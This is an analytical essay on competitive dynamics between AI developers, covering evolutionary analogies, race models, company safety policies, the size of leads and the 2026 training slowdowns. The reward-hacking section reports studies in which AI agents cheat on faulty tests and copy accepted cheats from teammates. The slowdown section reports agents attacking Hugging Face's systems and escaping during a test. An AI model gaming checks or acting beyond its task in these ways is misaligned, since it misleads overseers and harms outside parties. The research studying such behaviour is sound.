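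The damage also has to stay local for caution to recover afterwards. *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* describes a simulation of 144 sites, each starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. At 143 of them, the defectors eliminated the cooperators and then died out. At the remaining site, the defectors died out first, and the surviving cooperators recolonised the other sites. A disaster that reached all 144 sites would have left no cooperators to recolonise them.

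Restraint does not always win in such experiments. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an experiment with another virus, which infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in 24 networks of 12 populations each over about 20 viral generations. The fast-killing viruses killed quickly only when several viruses infected the same cell. This made them better at competing inside the cell but worse at reaching new hosts. They could still do well in a divided population, so separating populations does not guarantee restraint if the decisive competition takes place within each one.

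*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* adds that new populations have to form often enough that selfish mutants do not have time to take over the old ones. Similarly, if a cautious market stayed closed for long enough, some developers already in it could become less cautious and take over.

The experiments suggest that competition between AI developers depends partly on what an expansionist uses up and whether it has to live with the result. A company that exhausts a country's electricity supply or its regulators' patience hurts itself if that country is its main market. If it can move its data centres abroad and sell to customers elsewhere, it is more like a virus with unrestricted migration. Most AI software crosses borders easily, so this harm probably applies more to physical assets such as power plants and data centres than to the models themselves.

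### Yeast and toads at the edge

The viruses competed in territory that already contained hosts, but cooperation can gain a different advantage at the edge of an expanding population. Some yeast cells produce an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars they can eat. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a cell captures only about 1% of the simpler sugars it produces, and the rest drifts away and feeds its neighbours. Cheaters save resources by not making the enzyme, and eat the sugars that others produce. When producers and cheaters competed directly, usually neither eliminated the other.

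In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) let mixed populations of cooperating and cheating yeast spread into new territory. Cooperators became more common at the expanding front and could also outrun an invading wave of cheaters.

Cooperators have an advantage at the edge because it is sparse. *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions* (Korolev, 2013) models populations in which cooperators do better at low density and cheaters at high density. Where cells are few, they get little sugar from neighbours, so the small amount a cooperator keeps for itself matters more. The pioneers and their descendants are therefore mostly cooperators. If pure cooperators expand faster than cheaters can invade them, the population splits into a wave of cooperators followed by a wave of cheaters.

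If the waves do not split, cheaters slow the whole expansion. Cheaters also spread faster alongside cooperators than they could alone or by invading cooperators from behind. Even when the cooperators escape, the cheaters keep advancing, so the cooperators stay ahead only while there is new territory to expand into.

Other experiments on expansion have had conflicting results. Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, also found that growing outwards helped yeast cooperators, which lose to cheaters in direct competition. But Luo, Lu and colleagues, in *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, studied bacteria that cooperate by swarming across a surface, and found that cheaters invaded over repeated cycles of expansion on solid material, but not in well-mixed liquid.

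The yeast cooperators are also an imperfect stand-in for cautious developers. They don't restrain themselves, and they win at the edge because growth there depends on something they produce. Cautious developers would have a similar advantage in markets that no AI developer could enter without first earning trust, such as selling to a health service that had never used AI and would not buy an untested product. A developer that had paid for the testing might get in first. Once the service trusted AI in general, careless rivals could follow, benefiting from trust they had not helped create.

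Cane toads, unlike AI developers, can spread without earning revenue. People introduced them to Australia in 1935 to control insects in sugar cane, and they have been spreading ever since. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that the invasion had accelerated, and that longer-legged toads moved faster and reached new areas first. According to Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016), in *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the front's speed rose over 80 years from around 15 km a year to 60 km a year. Toads from the front travel faster and further than those from long-settled areas, and their offspring inherit these traits.

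In Fisher's formula, if a typical toad travels four times as far in a year and the growth rate stays the same, D rises sixteenfold and the front moves four times as fast. Leg length only partly explains why the toads spread faster. *It is lonely at the front* reports that relative leg length first fell as the toads crossed Australia, and rose again only in the populations at the very front.

The fastest toads in each generation reach the edge together, so they breed with one another, and some of their offspring are faster still. Slower toads are absent because they have not arrived yet. Speed can therefore increase even if it doesn't help a toad survive. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this process spatial sorting in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*.

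These cases differ in what a group needs to spread into new territory. A virus with only local migration needs living hosts nearby, so exploiting them too aggressively harms it. Yeast at the edge needs sugar that cooperators release. A toad finds food and water already there, gains from arriving first, and faces no penalty at the edge for hurrying.

An AI market resembles Australia during the toads' spread if customers are ready to buy and stay with the first product that reaches them. The developers at the market's edge would then be the fastest ones, even if cautious developers did better wherever they competed directly with fast ones. Firms at the edge could also become faster by hiring from and copying each other, much as fast toads breed with each other. However, the toad example can't show what happens when cautious and expansionist groups meet, because the slow toads were not holding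 back for anyone's benefit.

Behind the edge, the front between the two strategies moves as usual. Suppose expansionists enter empty territory at 10 km a year, and cautious groups then displace them at 2.1 km a year, the speed when x* is 0.18. The belt of land held by expansionists would widen by 7.9 km a year until the empty territory ran out, and only then begin to shrink.

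## How cautious developers become incautious

Caution could disappear from an industry even if every company survives, because cautious developers that are losing to expansionist rivals can switch strategy. In most of the models so far, developers switch only by copying a rival that earns more. A real developer might also match a rival's latest move before anyone knows whether it worked, or take more risks because it has fallen behind.

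Suppose a rival skips its safety tests and releases a product early. A developer that copies success waits for the results and drops its own tests only if the product succeeds. A developer that matches its rival's moves drops its tests straight away. A developer that panics at falling behind drops them only if the release puts the rival ahead, but it would do the same if a careful rival overtook it through better research. When private risk is high, unsafe rivals tend to fail, so a developer that copies success is more likely to stay cautious. High private risk has less effect on the other two developers, because they may drop their tests before any accident happens.

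Matching can even end caution by mistake. Take two developers that each copy the other's last move, and suppose that in any round a developer about to be safe has a probability ε of being unsafe instead, perhaps because it believed a false rumour about its rival. Nothing corrects the slip, since every unsafe move gets an unsafe reply. If ε is 1%, both developers are permanently unsafe after about 150 rounds on average. Now suppose that each developer also forgives, answering an unsafe move with a safe one with probability δ. In the long run, each is then unsafe for a fraction of the time equal to

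ε / (ε + δ)

If two developers forgive one unsafe move in ten, they act unsafely only about 9% of the time. The calculation doesn't include payoffs, so developers following these rules would behave the same way whether private risk was 0.1 or 0.9.

### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the creators of the race model, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, and the experiment used the race model's round payoffs and speed advantage of 1.5. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each time, and it lasted 9.6 rounds on average. The player who had made more progress won a prize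 of 100 units, and tied players split it.

A participant who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. In the 60% group, someone who was unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

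The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants were unsafe just as often under the 90% maximum as under the 60% one, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group, which was unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption reverses this difference, but the regressions and the discussion match the direction given here.) Private risk therefore influenced participants much less than it influences the race model's outcome.

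The researchers then looked for other explanations. The table shows how much two circumstances multiplied the odds that a participant who had chosen safely in the previous round would then choose unsafely. The second row applies when the rival had also chosen safely in that round.

| Circumstance | Main regression | Also allowing for the first-round choice | Allowing for each pair's overall level |
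|---|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | 1.90 (p = 0.001) | 1.83 (p = 0.002) | 1.33 (p = 0.057) |
| Participant was one step further behind | 1.27 (p = 0.113) | 1.34 (p = 0.048) | 1.33 (p = 0.064) |

Here p is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if there were no real effect. Multiplying the odds by 1.83 raises a 50% chance to about 65%, and multiplying them by 1.34 raises a 50% chance to about 57%. A rival has to be unsafe in two more rounds than the participant to get a full step ahead.

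The last column weakens the case that players match their rivals' moves. Some pairs were unsafe throughout, so one player's unsafe moves would tend to follow the other's even if neither was reacting. When each pair is given its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move shrinks. But this correction may go too far, because players who react to each other can also make their pair unsafe throughout.

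The evidence for panic is weaker still, despite the paper's title. The effect of falling behind is near the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis and misses it in the others. It also appears mainly among players who had just been safe. Among those who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their original hypotheses failed, and they caution against treating them as cause and effect.

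Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The model reproduced the higher level of unsafe play in the 10% group. When selection was strong, meaning that payoffs heavily influenced whose strategy was copied, the most successful strategy was always unsafe at the lowest risk, starting unsafe and then copying at the middle risk, and starting safe and then copying at the highest. But the model fitted the participants best when payoffs had little influence. At that setting, a player who earned 20 units more than another would have only a 55% chance of having their strategy copied.

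The experiment supports, with some uncertainty, the idea that people tend to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own, even at considerable risk to themselves. This fit provides little evidence about panic, because none of the four strategies responds to being behind. It also can't show that people copied success, since each pair ran only one race and nobody could see what had worked for other pairs.

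### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers can't randomly assign reckless rivals to real companies, but they can do the equivalent with AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to write code aimed at the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

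When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw in the record a cheat that the automated check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

These agents were not competing, and a teammate's cheat took nothing from them. Imitation can therefore spread unsafe behaviour without competition. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission and because it gives them a method that works when every honest attempt fails.

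The experiments provide evidence that agents cheat both because they think cheating is permitted and because they have seen how to do it. In one, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, although they had seen no cheat to copy. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that saw them still cheated. They could see that the cheats were not permitted, but they could also see how the cheats worked. Penalising an unsafe developer might likewise leave its rivals knowing how it got ahead.

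Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without being told whether it had been accepted. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one of the two problems, the proportion of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

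The planted cheaters can't have caused all of this directly. Each had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents whose behaviour was free to vary, so most of the 11% who cheated at the start had not seen the planted cheat. Some may have cheated because they saw others fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. Similarly, seeing careful developers lose could make others reckless, even before anyone sees a reckless developer win.

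Cheating also depended on the task. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although their networks also contained a planted cheater. Vaid randomised which agents were next to the planted cheater but not which had other cheating neighbours, so the team experiments are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

Agents did not always start cheating after they saw a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behavior. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no developer's models can be assumed immune.

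Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. If companies respond similarly, objections to a rival's unsafe practice would work better before customers and regulators have accepted it.

The habit also persisted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The notes passed on little of the inclination to cheat, so replacing agents regularly might restore some of a team's lost caution.

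### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have written conditions about their competitors into their safety policies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2025) reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

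This is a restrained form of matching. Checking the facts first makes OpenAI less likely to react to a false rumour, which keeps ε low. The promise to remain more protective stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, as every developer does in Polborn's model. The test for added risk may constrain OpenAI less, because once a dangerous system is available without safeguards, a second may add little to the overall risk. Several developers could loosen their safeguards on those grounds, one after another.

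Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes them, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it committed to try to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

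OpenAI can thus loosen its requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic intends to tighten its practice if its rivals do. The two policies resemble the conditional strategies in the human experiment, which differ only in their first move, but only loosely, because Anthropic's own plans still include substantial safeguards. Two developers that start with strict standards and copy each other will keep those standards unless one makes a mistake. If each waits for the other to adopt stricter standards, neither will, even though each would do so if the other did.

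Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. The company also wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards it had needed up to then had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but it wrote that one company might be unable to provide the strongest ones alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

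Without rivals, Anthropic could have dealt with these technical and political problems by pausing, as its old policy required. With rivals, a pause meant losing ground, so the problems became reasons to drop the promise. The company was acting on a forecast, though, not copying a successful rival or matching a move that one had already made.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside review published in July, found the same trend at other companies. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, and that some had made their commitments depend on competitors. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks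 across the board".

The review is stronger evidence of what the policies contained than of why they changed. OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic's revision, but four companies facing the same customers and politics might have weakened their promises without copying anyone. The panel relied mainly on public documents and the companies' own answers, and graded without fixed weights. The institute works to reduce extreme risks from AI and prefers a demanding standard for caution.

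The same review found some movement towards caution. Five of the nine companies had published and updated safety frameworks, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a more detailed one. Companies described their safety procedures more fully but promised less about when they would stop.

### The race to the top

Developers can copy care as well as recklessness. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media can have a similar effect.

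The race model gives an idea of how strong this attraction has to be. Take a private risk of 0.6, at which unsafe developers would otherwise win from any starting mix. Suppose that when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, staff and customers who prefer safety add h to its payoff and take h from its rival's, in units of the prize per round. The payoffs become

| Payoff to | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
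|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | h |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 − h | 0.3 |

A safe population can now resist an unsafe newcomer if h exceeds 0.1, or a tenth of the prize. A lone safe developer can spread among unsafe ones only if h exceeds 0.3. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting mix. At h = 0.2, safe developers prevail if they start as more than half of the population. Keeping a safe industry safe therefore takes less pressure from staff and customers than changing an unsafe one.

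A practice that barely slows a developer down would need much less support than this, which may explain what has spread so far. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. Some companies added filters to block help with biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same principles. Publishing a framework or adding a filter costs a company far less than halting development. The leading companies have since weakened their promises to halt, so the evidence for a race to the top is strongest for the practices that interfere least with development.

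Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both, so that they copy its safety practices but also hurry towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place. The strategy therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic gains by leading rather than following closely, compared with how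 much faster its rivals move as a result, but neither writer measures either effect.

Mowshowitz also questions the evidence from recruits. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company values, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. He grants that the effects are usually good. A rival may adopt a useful safeguard because of this mistake, though it may drop the safeguard if it learns that few recruits cared.

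Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals gain an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on AI capabilities at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

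In this account, developers become less cautious even though nobody stops caring about safety. Asking a laboratory's staff whether they are worried about AI would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the laboratory is still cautious.

Zarkesh argues in the letter that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. As a former insider, Zarkesh is a good witness to how colleagues justified their decisions. The claim about acceleration is harder to assess, because we would need to know how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh also gives the company a great deal of credit, including for its safety research and recent sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run.

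The letter's most original argument is that a company has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals if it justifies its speed by the danger they pose, because thinking better of them would make its own conduct harder to defend. Tan's "saviour premium", the extra incentive to race that comes from trusting one's own safeguards more than a rival's, shows how much such opinions can matter. When a disaster would mean a loss of 200, the premium made up 20 of the 70 that a developer gained by deploying first. That developer gave its own system a 60% chance of being safe, and would prefer to let its rival go first only if it gave the rival's system more than an 85% chance.

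On these numbers, mistrust strengthens the incentive to race but is not its main cause, because the prize accounts for the remaining 50. Zarkesh thinks there is reason for greater trust because OpenAI decided to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which companies could use to agree on a pace. The letter concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure out of self-interest.

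## How much caution a lead can pay for

If competitors agreed on a pace, they could all slow down without any of them losing ground. A developer that slows down alone has to pay for it out of its lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. Suppose that the lead is L months and that the developer now moves at a fraction f of its rival's pace. (L stood for damage in the calculation about viruses.) It loses 1 − f months of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after

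L / (1 − f) months

| Lead | Full stop | Half the rival's pace | 80% of the rival's pace | 90% of the rival's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | 120 months |

A six-month lead therefore lasts 30 months if the leader works at 80% of its rival's pace, and six months if it stops completely. Safe developers in the race model move at two-thirds of their unsafe rivals' speed, so a six-month lead would last 18 months. To finish that race first, a safe developer would have to start with more than a third of the work already done.

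Slowing down instead of stopping makes a lead last longer, but it doesn't allow more total delay. After 30 months at 80% of full speed, a developer has made 24 months of progress. It is six months behind where it would have been at full speed, the same as if it had stopped for six months. A developer that never wants to fall behind its competitors can delay by at most the length of its lead, however it spreads the delay out.

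How a developer spreads its slowdown over time may still matter for safety. Stopping gives researchers six months to work on the existing models before anything more dangerous arrives. Pacing gives them 30 months and newer models to study, but the danger grows in the meantime. A developer that wants its safety research to keep up may also have to slow down more sharply than this. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, so a leader that slowed to match it would lose a six-month lead in a year.

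### How the leader's margin limits its safety

A leader may not want to use its whole lead for safety, and its rivals may not let it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) calculates how much safety a leader can maintain when every team responds to the others.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and with 1, it thinks a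 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the gap in capability between the top two teams the margin, and the leader's safety level S. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below S minus the margin. Its choices are worth

- overtaking: S − margin
- letting the leader win: S × (1 − e)

The second team stays back as long as overtaking is worth no more than letting the leader win. The highest level of safety at which this holds is

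S = margin / enmity

or 1 if the margin is larger than the enmity. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the same margin pays for a safety level of 0.6. A lead thus buys more caution when the losers would mind losing less, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

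More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The best of n teams leads the second by μ/(n + 1) on average, so going from two teams to five halves the expected lead. But in Polborn's model, extra competitors reduced the danger.

The effect of information is more surprising. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

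| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows nothing about its position might be well ahead, and cutting precautions would then only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting them, since it will rarely win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team has to take risks if a rival is close behind.

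More teams can reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capabilities and these matter a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish test scores for their models, which brings them closer to the most dangerous case. But teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to one another, and pacing is easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress. Information about capabilities is therefore most dangerous when it arrives too late for anyone to agree to slow down.

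### How large the leads are

Companies' own estimates of their leads are rough. In a November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, had put US systems "at least several months ahead" and called such estimates uncertain.

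Outside researchers have measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. A common method is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

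The gap is wider for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a November analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

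| Gap | Size | Date (2026) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Rarely more than a few months | November | Amodei's estimate, quoted by StanislavKrym |
| US over Chinese models | At least several months | May | Estimates cited by Anthropic |
| US over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6–12 months | November | Amodei's estimate, quoted by StanislavKrym |
| Closed over open-weight | About 4.4 months | September | Length of tasks, Mozilla |
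| Closed over open-weight, cyber skills | 6–7 months | November | Index of cyber tests, Barry |
| Closed over open-weight | 93 days | December | Date of matching score, Raschka |

The open-weight measurements count how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The arithmetic of leads needs the time the follower will take to cover the same ground, which is shorter if the follower moves faster. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and for open models it doubles every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would need only about 3.1 months to cover the 4.4-month gap. They would draw level with the closed models after

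3.1 / (1 − 3.9/5.5) ≈ 11 months

even if no closed developer slowed down on purpose. That assumes both trends continue, but followers that learn by copying may slow down as they get closer.

The choice of test also affects the answer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for models from different periods, because each test reflects what mattered when it was designed. The gap between closed and open models is not the same as the gap between the United States and China, because some open models are American and, according to Anthropic's May paper, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. These measurements also leave out unreleased models, which may matter most in a race.

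A cautious developer can safely delay only by as much as its lead over the closest rival that won't slow down. For a US company acting alone, that rival is probably another US company, and the lead is a few months at most. If all the US companies slowed down together, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei estimates at up to a year. Coordination among US companies could therefore allow a delay several times as long, even if no laboratory in China took part.

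### The slowdowns of 2026

During a test of OpenAI's models in July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early in August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber risks.

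On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

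In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended, could now greatly reduce the risk.

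He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

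His rivals responded the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

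Amodei had also set a limit on his own proposal. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed down by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. That night he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. The challenge was a fair test of sincerity, but it asked each company to give up its small lead over its US rivals, whereas Amodei's plan was for the companies to use their larger joint lead over China.

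OpenAI paused training again within two weeks, as Kahn reported on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He was ready to extend it, according to *Anthropic CEO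 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, a small version of a speed limit that Amodei wants in law.

Both companies slowed down voluntarily, but OpenAI was reacting to its own failures, while Anthropic said it was acting in advance. That makes Anthropic's delay the better answer to Sacks, though outsiders can't easily check it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had access to the training schedule and were free to publish their findings.

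### What the slowdowns cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when US companies are so close together. If the delay stopped all progress, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company. It would use up about 23% of a six-month lead over China, or 12% of a 12-month lead.

Lifland estimates a far smaller effect, because Anthropic's other research continues. In his group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If so, Anthropic is moving at about 94% of its normal pace during those six weeks. If the company kept up the 14-day wait, Lifland expects it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four.

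By these estimates, the delay barely affects Anthropic's position and gives the world only a few extra days before dangerous AI arrives. It could still be worthwhile for its stated purpose, which is to secure the weights before a more capable model exists. That work takes calendar time, and Anthropic gains six weeks for it even if its research hardly slows down.

The burden of OpenAI's precautions is easier to see but hard to total. The company said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a developer monitored all its work this way, and its pace was proportional to the computing power left over, it would move at 1/1.2, or 83%, of the pace of an unmonitored rival with the same computing power. A six-month lead would then last three years. OpenAI monitors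 only some of its work, so monitoring probably slows it less than this.

The investigation cost very little compared with OpenAI's revenue. Experts told Fortune that the computing for it had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue in the quarter to June was $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

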